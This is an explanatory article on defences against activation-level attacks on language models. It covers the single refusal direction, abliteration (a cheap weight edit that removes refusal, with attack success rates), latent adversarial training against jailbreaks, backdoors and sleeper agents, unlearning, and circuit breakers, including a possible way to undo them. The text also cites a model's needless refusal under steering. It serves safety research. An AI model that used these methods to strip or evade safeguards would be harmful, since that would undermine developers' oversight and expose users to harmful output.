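# Training language models to resist activation perturbation: latent adversarial training, circuit breakers and hardened refusal

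## What is an activation perturbation, and why can it undo safety training?

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them in stages, and converts the last of them into a prediction of the next word. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. An activation perturbation is any change someone makes to them while the model runs, by adding or removing something. It can completely change the answer even if the prompt stays the same.

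Developers make chat models safe by fine-tuning them (training them further, on a smaller set of examples) to follow ordinary instructions and refuse harmful ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed that a perturbation requiring only a few lines of arithmetic switches those refusals off in many openly published models and leaves their other abilities nearly intact. Researchers have since built training methods meant to make models withstand such changes. Latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave well while an optimised perturbation pushes it to behave badly. Circuit breakers disrupt the model's internal states when it starts to produce harmful output. Other methods harden refusal itself.

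### Activations and the residual stream

Most of today's chat models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers that runs to thousands of entries in a model of any size. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 18 in the shallowest model that Arditi and colleagues studied and 80 in the deepest. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a second step called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each computes a new one and adds it to what is already there:

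h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream is the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) traces the name to the fact that layers add to this vector rather than replace it. In most of what follows, an activation is the state of the vector at one layer and one token position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream at any layer as the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Whatever a component adds at one layer therefore carries on to all the later ones. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) makes this point about the model's own components, but it applies equally to a vector added from outside, so a change at a single layer can be enough to undo safety training.

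A vector with thousands of entries is also a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and we can measure how far that point lies along any chosen direction. Many researchers work from the hypothesis that a model represents a concept as a direction, so that the distance along it measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues separate a weak version of this hypothesis, that some concepts are represented this way, from a strong version, that all are. The weak version has good experimental support, but the strong version has known counterexamples. The attack on refusal only requires the weak version to be true.

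### Adding a direction and removing it

Let h be an activation and r a direction of length 1. The first basic operation adds a multiple of r:

h + αr

Here α sets the strength, and researchers call the fixed direction r a steering vector. If h = (3, 1) and r = (1, 0), then α = 2 gives (5, 1) and α = −2 gives (1, 1), so only the first entry changes.

The other operation, directional ablation, removes whatever h has along r:

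h − (r·h)r

The dot product r·h multiplies matching entries and sums them, here 3×1 + 1×0 = 3. Ablation therefore gives (3, 1) − 3(1, 0) = (0, 1).

Adding with α = −3 would have had the same effect on this activation, but not on (−1, 4), which addition would change to (−4, 4) and ablation to (0, 4). Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, while ablation sets every activation's component along r to zero. Ablation also destroys information. Both (3, 1) and (8, 1) become (0, 1), and no later computation on that vector can determine which one it came from.

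In real models, the interesting directions rarely line up with a single entry, but the same formulas apply. For r = (0.6, 0.8) and the same h, the dot product is 2.6 and ablation leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along r.

The strength of a steering vector, α, is hard to set in practice. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested steering vectors for 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts). As α grew, the target trait became stronger and then faded, while the text kept getting less coherent. Coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100 across all steering trials, against about 88 when a prompt asked for the behaviour. Steerability means how far a given vector moves behaviour while the output stays coherent, so any claim about it needs both measurements. Bas and Novak also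 found that unwanted traits such as sycophancy and power seeking were among the easiest to amplify, and they flag this as a risk from adversaries, so refusal is probably not the only target worth attacking, though it is the best studied.

### One direction for refusal

To perturb refusal, one first has to estimate its direction in the model's activations. The standard estimate is the difference of means, which is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average activation on harmless prompts.

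r = mean(h on harmful prompts) − mean(h on harmless prompts)

Suppose two harmful prompts produce the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two harmless ones produce (0, 3) and (2, 1). The means are (4, 2) and (1, 2), and their difference is (3, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. The second entry varied from prompt to prompt, as the topic of a request would, so averaging cancelled it. Only the first entry remains, because it differed consistently between the groups.

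Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed a difference at every layer and at several token positions, then kept the candidate for each model that controlled refusal best on separate prompts while disturbing harmless behaviour least. They did this for 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

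They then tested the effects of removing and adding the direction. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench test set. When they ablated the direction at every layer and token position, the models refused less often and gave unsafe answers. When they added the direction at just one layer while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, the models began to refuse those. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. Both results are what one would expect if the direction controls refusal rather than merely accompanying it.

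It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might encode something like "harm" or "danger", since harmful and harmless prompts differ in that too. They describe their work as an existence proof and do not claim to have found the best way to extract the direction. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, repeated both tests on two later models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and again found one direction sufficient for safety refusals. However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for different categories of refusal.

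### Making the change permanent

Ablation as described so far has to happen every time the model runs. Arditi and colleagues showed that one edit to the weights does the same job for good. Every matrix W that writes to the residual stream becomes

W → (I − rrᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and rrᵀ is the matrix that picks out the component along r. For r = (1, 0), the factor I − rrᵀ has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying by it wipes the first row of W and keeps the second, so if the original matrix would have written (3, 3) to the stream, the edited one writes (0, 3).

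This edit gives the same result as ablation. The token's first vector comes from an edited matrix, so the stream starts with no component along r, and no later edited matrix adds one. Ablation lets each original matrix add a component along r and then removes it, which leaves the same stream at every step.

This edit is commonly known as abliteration. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) calls it the standard recipe behind the popular "uncensored" versions of open models. It needs no examples of harmful answers and no further training, and Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under five dollars.

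They tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and used a classifier to judge whether each answer was harmful. The attack success rate is the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer. The system prompt in the table is the set of standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation.

| Model | Unmodified, default system prompt | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
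|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

On the Qwen models, the edit did about as well as GCG, an attack that searches for a separate string of characters to append to each request. The Llama-2 models look much more resistant in the middle column. The explicit safety guidelines in their default system prompt may be part of the reason, but they can't be all of it, because giving the Qwen models the same text made no significant difference. Anyone who has the weights can leave out the system prompt, so I think the last column is the relevant one for open models.

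The edit reduces general ability only slightly. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, changed by −1.4 to +0.1 points, and scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by −0.7 to +1.5. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test about misconceptions and conspiracy theories, on which all five models lost 1.0 to 3.5 points. Benchmarks like these may not detect other changes. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* compared two newer models with their abliterated versions on a decision task that never provoked a refusal, so any difference had to be a side effect. Abliteration made the Gemma model express less confidence and the Qwen model more. Abliteration therefore changes a model somewhat but leaves it largely intact, so the side effects will seldom matter to an attacker.

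Safety training leaves refusal vulnerable because it rewards refusal only on the activations that the model's own layers produce in response to prompts. It doesn't reward refusal after somebody has altered those activations, or discourage the model from routing the decision through one direction. This explanation is inferred from how the training works, but an experiment by Arditi and colleagues is consistent with it. They took an adversarial suffix, a string that makes a model comply when appended to a harmful request, and measured how strongly the activations in Qwen 1.8B aligned with the refusal direction. The alignment stayed strong with random suffixes, but the adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level of harmless requests. Some attacks through the prompt may therefore work through the same internal change, in which case training against perturbation could help against them as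 well. The evidence for this is one suffix on one small model.

### Who can change the activations

Perturbing activations directly requires control over the model's computation. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this control because they can run the model on their own machine. The developer has it too, as does a company that runs the model for others. An ordinary user of a hosted model can influence activations only through the prompt.

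Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *INSEP* that any protection for an open-weight model must be in the weights before release. After that, the publisher can't filter inputs, limit the rate of requests, monitor use or revoke access, as the operator of a hosted model can. People who download the weights have full access to the model and can use as much offline computing time as they like. They can estimate the refusal direction from any prompts and at any layer they choose.

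Developers and attackers perform the same mathematical operation. A developer who wants more refusals adds αr, and an attacker who wants fewer adds −αr or ablates the direction. Often even the sign is the same. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of how answer formats affect refusal, checks its estimated direction by adding it on questions the model had answered and removing it on questions the model had refused, and the removal is identical to the attack. Developers also use steering vectors to limit sycophancy during fine-tuning, among other things. When the activation (3, 1) becomes (0, 1), the new vector doesn't show who changed it or why. A model trained to behave as if the change had never happened would therefore seem to resist developers' changes as well as attackers'.

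### Ordinary adversarial training

The defences borrow their basic design from image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make a network misclassify it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote the remedy as a problem with two nested steps: minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum runs over every δ in a set S. In this formula, x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner step holds the weights fixed and searches for the change δ that raises the loss most, taking repeated small steps uphill and pulling δ back whenever it leaves S. The outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image, and the two steps repeat. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best network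 for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy and their network for small colour photographs 46%. The training protects only against changes in S, and only as far as the inner search finds the harmful ones. For images, S was a limit on how far each pixel could move. Activations have no such obvious limit, so whoever trains a model to resist perturbation has to choose which layers to perturb and how large the change can be.

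## How does latent adversarial training work?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is adversarial training that perturbs a model's activations instead of its inputs. "Latent" refers to these internal states. Researchers developed the method because they worried that future models might behave well in every test and badly afterwards, and only later applied it to today's chat models.

### Where the idea came from

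Adversarial training needs an input on which the model fails, but some failures may have triggers that nobody can produce. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) gives an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano of a model that misbehaves only when shown the prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors nobody has published. The model would pass every round of adversarial training, because its trainers would have to factor the number to trigger the behaviour. Somebody might still publish the factors after deployment. The same problem arises with any condition that is easier for a model to detect than for its trainers to create.

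Christiano's remedy, which Hubinger develops, was to make the adversary's job easier. The adversary only has to describe a situation, such as "an input that contains the factors", and an overseer estimates how likely the model is to misbehave in it. Christiano required that it be easy enough for the model to behave acceptably in every situation the adversary can describe, and that the adversary can easily find any situation in which it wouldn't. Nobody can run a model on a description, so the overseer has to understand the model's internals. Hubinger concluded that the scheme had little chance of working without good tools for understanding them.

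*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) proposes letting the adversary change the model's activations, a method that trainers can run in practice. It calls the model in training the Agent and its adversary the Surgeon. The Agent processes an input, the Surgeon searches for a change to the Agent's internal state that raises the Agent's loss, and the trainer updates the Agent with that change held fixed. If the RSA-2048 model contains an internal switch that turns on when the factors appear, the Surgeon only has to find and flip that switch, which doesn't require knowing the factors.

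An unrestricted Surgeon would always win, and the Agent would learn nothing useful. If the goal were a model that never outputs a certain word, for example, the Surgeon could push the last layer's activations towards that word. Jermyn therefore wanted to keep the Surgeon out of the last few layers, limit it to perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and bound the size of each change. A commenter objected to the last limit because, if the switch is a single activation that becomes very large when it is on, small changes can't flip it directly, and finding many small upstream changes that together flip it might be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter suggested limiting the total size of the changes instead, so that the Surgeon could make a few large ones or many small ones, and later work did use a limit of this kind. Another commenter asked whether the training might teach the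 Agent to hide the switch from the Surgeon without disconnecting it. A reply accepted that the training does push towards internals that are harder to attack. Jermyn thought LAT could not fix a model that was already robustly deceptive, so he wanted trainers to use it from the start.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested the proposal in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They reasoned that the space of possible inputs is vast, but a network's later layers represent those inputs in a more compressed and abstract form. A failure that is hard to trigger with any known input might therefore be easy to trigger by perturbing the network's activations.

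Some of these internal states may be impossible for any real input to produce because, as Casper and colleagues note, a layer doesn't usually map its inputs onto the whole of the next layer's space. Training on those states might make the model worse at ordinary tasks to guard against cases that can't happen. But they also saw promise in this, since a search that isn't tied to known inputs may find failures that developers haven't thought of. They clipped the perturbed activations to the range of the unperturbed ones in the same batch to keep the search out of irrelevant regions.

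The objection is much weaker for open-weight models, because anybody with the weights can set an activation to any value, even one that no text could produce. Yet Casper and colleagues' threat model explicitly excluded attackers with access to the activations. They perturbed activations in training to prepare the model for unforeseen inputs.

### The objective

Let f be the part of the network up to the perturbed layer and g the part after it, so that h = f(x) is the activation and g(h) the output. Casper and colleagues wrote untargeted LAT as

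minimise over θ the average of max L(g(f(x) + δ), y), where the maximum runs over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This is the formula for ordinary adversarial training with δ added after f instead of before it. The number ε limits the size of the perturbation, ‖δ‖, which is usually the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). The search is untargeted because it only makes the desired answer y less likely. If y is a refusal, the perturbation might make the model produce a harmful answer or nonsense, since either would make the refusal less likely.

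Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the search a specific target. Each of their harmful prompts came with a refusal, written here as y⁺, and a harmful answer, y⁻. For their tests on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), the search and the training minimised these two losses:

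search, over δ: −log P(y⁻ | h + δ) − log(1 − P(y⁺ | h + δ))

training, over θ: −log P(y⁺ | h + δ) − log(1 − P(y⁻ | h + δ))

P(y | h + δ) is the probability that the perturbed model gives to answer y. In each loss, the first term pulls the model towards one answer and the second pushes it away from the other. The two losses are identical except that the answers are swapped.

The perturbation gives the model a larger error to learn from, as a made-up case with one-word answers shows. Suppose the unperturbed model gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the harmful answer 0.05. The training loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.95, or about 0.16, so ordinary refusal training on this prompt would barely change the model. If a perturbation changes the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.6, the loss rises to −ln 0.3 − ln 0.4, or about 2.12.

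### One training step

A step of targeted LAT goes as follows:

1. Run a batch of harmful prompts through the model and add a perturbation δ to the residual stream at the chosen layers.
2. Compute the gradient of the search loss with respect to δ, which shows how each entry of δ affects the loss, and move δ a short way downhill. The weights stay fixed.
3. If δ has become longer than ε, shrink it back to length ε. With ε = 1, for example, (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). This correction is the "projection" in projected gradient descent, the standard name for the search.
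4. Repeat the second and third steps a set number of times.
5. Hold δ fixed and adjust the weights to lower the training loss.
6. Train on harmless prompts as well, without any perturbation.

Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed activations only at the prompt's token positions. The search for a perturbation and the training against it use different answers to the same prompt, so a perturbation tied to the tokens of one answer would not fit the other. A change to the prompt's activations works with both because attention carries its effect into whatever text follows.

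They got better results from perturbing several layers than from perturbing one, and settled on four spaced roughly evenly through the network (layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 in the jailbreak experiments). They optimised the four perturbations jointly but gave each its own L2 limit, so the search couldn't concentrate all the perturbation in a single layer. They chose the limit by trying several values. Casper and colleagues had perturbed only layer 4 of a 32-layer model.

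Layer 30 is close to the output, where Jermyn didn't want the Surgeon to operate. Restricting the perturbation to the prompt reduces this problem, because only the last position of the prompt leads directly to an output word, the first word of the answer. Changes at the other positions can affect the answer only through attention in the few remaining layers.

The sixth step prevents the model from learning to refuse everything. Every prompt in the first five steps is harmful, so a model that always refused would do very well on them. For Llama-2, Sheshadri and colleagues alternated LAT with ordinary fine-tuning on UltraChat, a set of harmless conversations. For Llama-3, they added a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and trained models' predictions on those conversations, which is zero when the predictions match and grows as they differ more. The KL penalty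 generally worked better. They attribute this to the penalty preserving the model's own way of answering, while fine-tuning makes the model imitate the dataset, which can hurt a capable model if the data are poor.

### Raising the margin or cutting the sensitivity

A toy model shows which kinds of change the training rewards. Suppose a model refuses whenever the score w·h + b is positive, where w is a fixed vector and b is a constant. On some harmful prompt the score is 4, which is the refusal margin. Let w = (3, 4), so its length ‖w‖ is 5. This length is the sensitivity, the most that a perturbation of h with length 1 can change the score.

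The worst perturbation of length 1 points directly against w, so δ = (−0.6, −0.8). It changes the score by 3×(−0.6) + 4×(−0.8) = −5. The score falls to 4 − 5 = −1 and the model stops refusing. In general, refusal survives every perturbation of length up to ε only if

margin − ε‖w‖ > 0

Training can satisfy this by raising the margin to 7, which leaves 7 − 5 = 2 after the worst perturbation, or by cutting the sensitivity to 3, which leaves 4 − 3 = 1. Either change defeats the attack, and the training loss doesn't determine which one occurs. Neither protects against a perturbation of length 2, which would reduce the scores to −3 and −2, respectively.

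If the margin rises, a developer can still use a steering vector of length 1 to move the score by up to 5, though from a higher starting value. If the sensitivity falls, the same vector can move the score by at most 3 in either direction. Making the model resist attackers would therefore make it harder to steer in the second case, but not necessarily in the first. Real networks aren't linear and can combine both changes. LAT also alters the directions in which a model encodes refusal, which this example leaves out.

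The toy model also shows why LAT needs to search for perturbations instead of drawing them at random. In a space with d dimensions, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of about 1/√d along any given direction. With d = 4,096 and a sensitivity of 5, a random perturbation would move the score by about 5/64, or 0.08, far less than the margin of 4. The optimised perturbation of the same length moves it by 5. To have a comparable effect in training, random perturbations must be far larger or act on many positions and layers at once.

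Random perturbations take much less compute than optimised ones because they need no inner search. Layer-wise adversarial patch training, a method from 2025, uses random perturbations when it trains the hidden layers. Casper and colleagues had earlier compared LAT with random perturbations of the same size. LAT, applied at the best layer they found, usually gave a better trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance.

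### The first experiments, and some that backfired

Casper and colleagues compared LAT with adversarial training and random perturbations on three tasks. In each, they poisoned the training data to implant backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. They then trained the models on clean data with each method, without using the triggers. Finally, they measured ordinary performance and whether the backdoors still worked. For the two classifiers, they also measured robustness to kinds of attack that hadn't appeared in training.

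LAT did best by far on images. The researchers scored each method by the area under the curve of its best trade-offs between ordinary and robust performance. LAT improved this area by 68% more than adversarial training did, both for new attacks and for backdoors triggered by a small patch in the image. For backdoors triggered by natural features of an image, the advantage was only 1.5%. On a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, it was about 1% for both attacks and backdoors. The researchers also chose the layer for LAT by trying several, so such small differences are weak evidence that LAT is better.

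The third task was text generation with Llama-2 7B. The model was fine-tuned on two datasets of good and bad answers, with the same eight backdoors inserted each time. LAT removed the backdoors better than adversarial training did on one dataset and worse on the other.

Some of the training made the models less robust. Adversarial training on images, with the usual limits on how much pixels could change, left most versions of the network more vulnerable to other kinds of attack. In Llama-2, all three methods entrenched backdoors at some settings and stopping points. Casper and colleagues point to a similar result from other researchers, who deliberately trained "sleeper agent" models to misbehave in response to a trigger and found that adversarial training strengthened the backdoor.

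The inner search can explain part of this. It finds the perturbations that most increase the loss on the training examples, and these may not include one that activates a backdoor with an unrelated trigger and response. Training then changes the weights to resist other perturbations, with no guarantee that it removes the backdoor. Casper and colleagues also found LAT less predictable than adversarial training and harder to configure. It was sensitive to the choice of layer, and they had no principled way to choose ε.

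### Jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT against jailbreaks on the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. They generated harmful requests with one language model, harmful answers with a second that was trained to be helpful, and refusals with Llama-2. Their baseline was refusal training, which uses the training loss given earlier without a perturbation. The full method perturbed the four hidden layers and the embeddings, which are the tokens' vectors before any layer has acted on them.

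They then tried six ways of getting harmful answers. The simplest was to make the request directly. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly. Prefilling supplies the opening words of a compliant answer for the model to continue. AutoPrompt and GCG both search for a string of characters to add to the request. The last attack combined GCG with a prompt full of examples of an assistant complying. The table shows the attack success rates for Llama-3 8B in percent.

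| Attack | Unmodified | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The average success rate of the six attacks fell from 19.6% to 6.0% with refusal training and to 1.8% with the full method. Refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable to PAIR. The full method had small side effects. MMLU accuracy fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones.

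The last column differs from the previous one in two ways, so the Llama-3 results don't show how much the latent perturbations contributed. The Llama-2 experiments are more informative. The unmodified Llama-2 model had rates of up to 27.7%, and refusal training with embedding perturbations alone reduced every rate to 4.3% or less. Adding latent perturbations gave the best average robustness of all the methods, but little room for improvement remained. On this evidence, perturbing the embeddings accounts for much of the improvement on Llama-2.

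The absolute success rates also depend heavily on the grader. Sheshadri and colleagues used an automatic grader, StrongReject, and estimated by hand that in some cases most of the successes it reported were false. The HarmBench grader counted far more attacks as successful. It put PAIR's success rate on the unmodified Llama-3 at 54.0%, compared with 8.9% under StrongReject. The ranking of the methods was similar under both. Manual attempts still produced a few successful jailbreaks of the trained Llama-3, such as a harmful request phrased as a school history question.

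Targeting the search improved robustness. When Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the Llama-3 experiment with an untargeted search, which only tried to prevent the refusal, the model's robustness was similar or slightly worse against most attacks, but much worse against prefilling and GCG. However, the model kept more of its general ability.

The clearest advantage of LAT was that it needed much less compute than R2D2, the strongest earlier method in the comparison. R2D2 is adversarial training with strings that GCG finds. GCG has to test large numbers of candidates because text consists of separate tokens, so a search can't move gradually from one string to another. LAT changes activations instead, which can move by any small amount in the direction given by the gradient. The full LAT method took 9 times as many passes through the network as plain refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times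 as many, or about 730 times as many as LAT. R2D2 used about 36 times as many GPU hours as LAT. On Llama-2, LAT matched or beat R2D2 on all but one of the measures of robustness and general ability.

All six attacks act through text, including prefilling, which supplies the start of the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore showed that training against activation perturbation carries over to text attacks, but they didn't measure resistance to activation perturbation itself. Resistance to LAT's perturbations wouldn't establish resistance to directional ablation either. LAT limits the size of its perturbations and applies them at four layers, to the prompt's tokens only, whereas ablation has none of these limits. Other researchers later attacked LAT models through their activations, and some built methods that train a model under ablation.

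### Backdoors and unlearning

Targeted LAT worked better against backdoors than the mixed results on Llama-2 had suggested. Sheshadri and colleagues used five models that other researchers had backdoored to answer harmfully when given a secret keyword. They trained each model to prefer harmless answers, both with and without LAT, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. The training data never included the keyword. A separate reward model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores.

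DPO alone had little effect on most of the backdoors. In the model where it worked best, it raised the score on prompts with the keyword from −7.0 to −1.3, while DPO with LAT raised it to 2.8. On prompts without the keyword, DPO with LAT scored 3.9, slightly below the 4.1 for DPO alone. LAT's weakest result was in a model whose score rose from −4.6 to about 0, compared with −4.3 for DPO alone. Adding LAT lowered MMLU by less than one point.

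These trainers knew roughly what the backdoors produced, so they could search for perturbations that led to the same kind of output, harmful answers. In the earlier Llama-2 experiments, the backdoors produced nonsense strings, which the search did not target. This difference probably explains much of the improvement, and it makes Sheshadri and colleagues' claim that LAT solves the sleeper-agent problem too strong for cases where nobody knows what the hidden behaviour is.

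They also used LAT for unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge. In one experiment, on the Harry Potter books, they searched for perturbations that helped the model recall the original text and trained it to fail at recall despite them. When questions came with a summary of the books, the original model scored 0.575 for familiarity with them. Unlearning without LAT reduced the score to 0.116, and adding LAT reduced it to 0.039. Adding LAT also lowered MMLU from 45.6% to 43.9%.

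Another experiment tested whether LAT could help models unlearn potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security. It improved both of the unlearning methods the researchers tried. They then attacked each model by fine-tuning it on the same two examples of the unwanted material for up to 20 steps. On average, this closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model when the unlearning hadn't used LAT, and 59.9% when it had. In the worst case, one of the methods without LAT lost all its effect on biology, and the model scored 63.0% after the attack, compared with 62.5% for the original. The model trained with the same method plus LAT recovered to 55.4%.

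Two examples can't contain that much biology, so most of the knowledge must have remained in the weights, though LAT made it harder to recover. Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesised that LAT removes the internal mechanisms behind unwanted behaviour, and they say their results support this but don't confirm it. The re-learning experiment seems to count against the strong form of that hypothesis, at least for knowledge.

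## How do circuit breakers work?

Refusal training and LAT both teach a model to decline harmful requests, but neither is aimed at what happens after an attacker gets past the refusal, when the model can usually write out the whole answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to make the internal states behind harmful text unusable, so that getting past the refusal would help the attacker little. Under attack, a model trained this way commonly starts the harmful answer, then produces meaningless text before it reveals anything. Their main method is representation rerouting (RR).

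"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" gives two reasons to expect the method to work. First, a model writes an answer one token at a time, so an attacker has to keep control over many steps, and the defence can interrupt any of them. Second, nobody can list all the prompts that might produce a harmful answer, but developers can collect a fair sample of the answers. If the states behind a harmful answer are the same whatever the prompt, training on those states should also protect against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

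RR trains without an adversary or perturbations, so any resistance to activation perturbation is a by-product. It skips LAT's inner search and runs for 150 steps on batches of 16 examples, which took 20 minutes on one GPU. There is also less reason to expect resistance to activation perturbation than to adversarial prompts, because someone who edits activations isn't limited to the states that text produces and can change the states that RR was trained to disrupt.

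### The training data

RR needs examples of text that should trigger the circuit breaker and text that shouldn't. For the first, called the circuit-breaker set, Zou and colleagues had an uncensored model write short harmful requests and answers across many categories. They dropped any example that overlapped closely with HarmBench's standard requests, which they planned to use for testing. The second, called the retain set, contains UltraChat conversations and XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. For Llama-3, which already refuses most harmful requests, they added examples of refusals to the retain set.

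Llama-3's tendency to refuse also complicates the circuit-breaker set. If a training example contains a harmful request followed by a harmful answer, the model's activations may reflect that tendency as well as the harmful content, and rerouting them could damage refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests and kept only the answers, so that the text produces the activations of a model that has already failed to refuse.

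In tests on Llama-3, expanding the circuit-breaker set with text that gets past refusal lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. It also lowered the score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, from 8.1 to 8.0. Leaving the refusals out of the retain set reduced the attack success rate further, to 0.6%, but MT-Bench fell to 7.7. The final retain set therefore includes the refusals to keep the model useful, although this weakens its protection.

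### The two losses

Let h be the original model's activation on some token and h′ the activation of the model in training on the same token of the same text. On the circuit-breaker set, training minimises the rerouting loss:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = (h·h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The ReLU operation replaces negative values with zero.

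Suppose the original activation is (1, 0). Before training, h′ is also (1, 0) and the loss is 1. If training turns h′ to (0.6, 0.8), which still has length 1, the loss falls to 0.6. At (0, 2) the loss is 0, even though h′ is twice as long. The loss is also 0 at (−1, 0), where the cosine is −1, so turning h′ past a right angle doesn't lower the loss further. That seems sensible, since a reversed vector carries the same information as the original with the sign flipped.

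The retain loss is the ordinary distance between the activations:

retain loss = ‖h − h′‖

If the original activation on a harmless text is (1, 0) and training moves it to (1.3, 0.4), the loss is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. This loss penalises changes in length as well as direction, so activations on harmless text should stay close to their original values.

One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch from the circuit-breaker set and another from the retain set.
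2. Run both through a frozen copy of the original model and through the model in training, and record the activations at layers 10 and 20.
3. Compute the rerouting loss on the first batch and the retain loss on the second.
4. Multiply the rerouting loss by α(1 − t/2T) and the retain loss by αt/2T, then add them. Here t is the current step, T the total number of steps and α a constant.
5. Adjust the trainable weights to lower the sum.

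For Llama-3, α was 10, so the rerouting multiplier falls steadily from 10 to 5 during training while the retention multiplier rises from 0 to 5. At first, training therefore mainly disrupts harmful states, and it puts more weight on repairing the damage to harmless ones as it continues.

In the fifth step, Zou and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to a frozen network, because it made training more stable and preserved more ability than changing the original weights directly. They put these adapters in every layer up to 20. Later layers keep their original weights and receive activations unlike any they learned to process, which probably explains the gibberish. Others have kept the same two target layers. *HARC* (2026), for example, used layers 10 and 20 when retraining RR on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B for comparison with its own defence.

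### What happens to the activations

To check whether the training had the intended effect, Zou and colleagues gave Llama-3 the opening words of a harmful answer and compared its activations with and without RR. The cosine similarity between the two began to fall sharply at layers 10 and 20 while the model was still processing the supplied words, but barely changed at layer 5. In Mistral-7B, disguising the spelling of one incriminating word delayed the effect until the model had begun to generate text. The circuit breaker therefore seems to depend on the model recognising the content, and it can act late.

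The activations also became much longer, although neither loss requires this on harmful text. The example of (0, 2) shows that a longer activation can have zero rerouting loss. The growth probably happens because the adapters can leave the original (1, 0) in the residual stream and add (0, k). The cosine between (1, k) and (1, 0) is 1/√(1 + k²), which is 0.45 for k = 2 and 0.10 for k = 10. Training can therefore bring the loss close to zero by adding a long vector at right angles to the original, without erasing the original.

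Later layers rescale their input before using it, so with k = 10 the original component would shrink to about a tenth of what they receive. It would still be present, and someone who can edit the activations might recover it by removing the added vector. Zou and colleagues reported the increase in length but didn't test this explanation. They noted that a developer can use the change to detect that the circuit breaker has activated, then stop the model and show the user an ordinary refusal message.

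### The unlearning method behind RR

RR grew out of RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced alongside a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. RMU also uses one loss to disrupt activations on dangerous text and another to preserve them on harmless text. The difference is in the first:

RMU's forget loss = ‖h′ − c·u‖²

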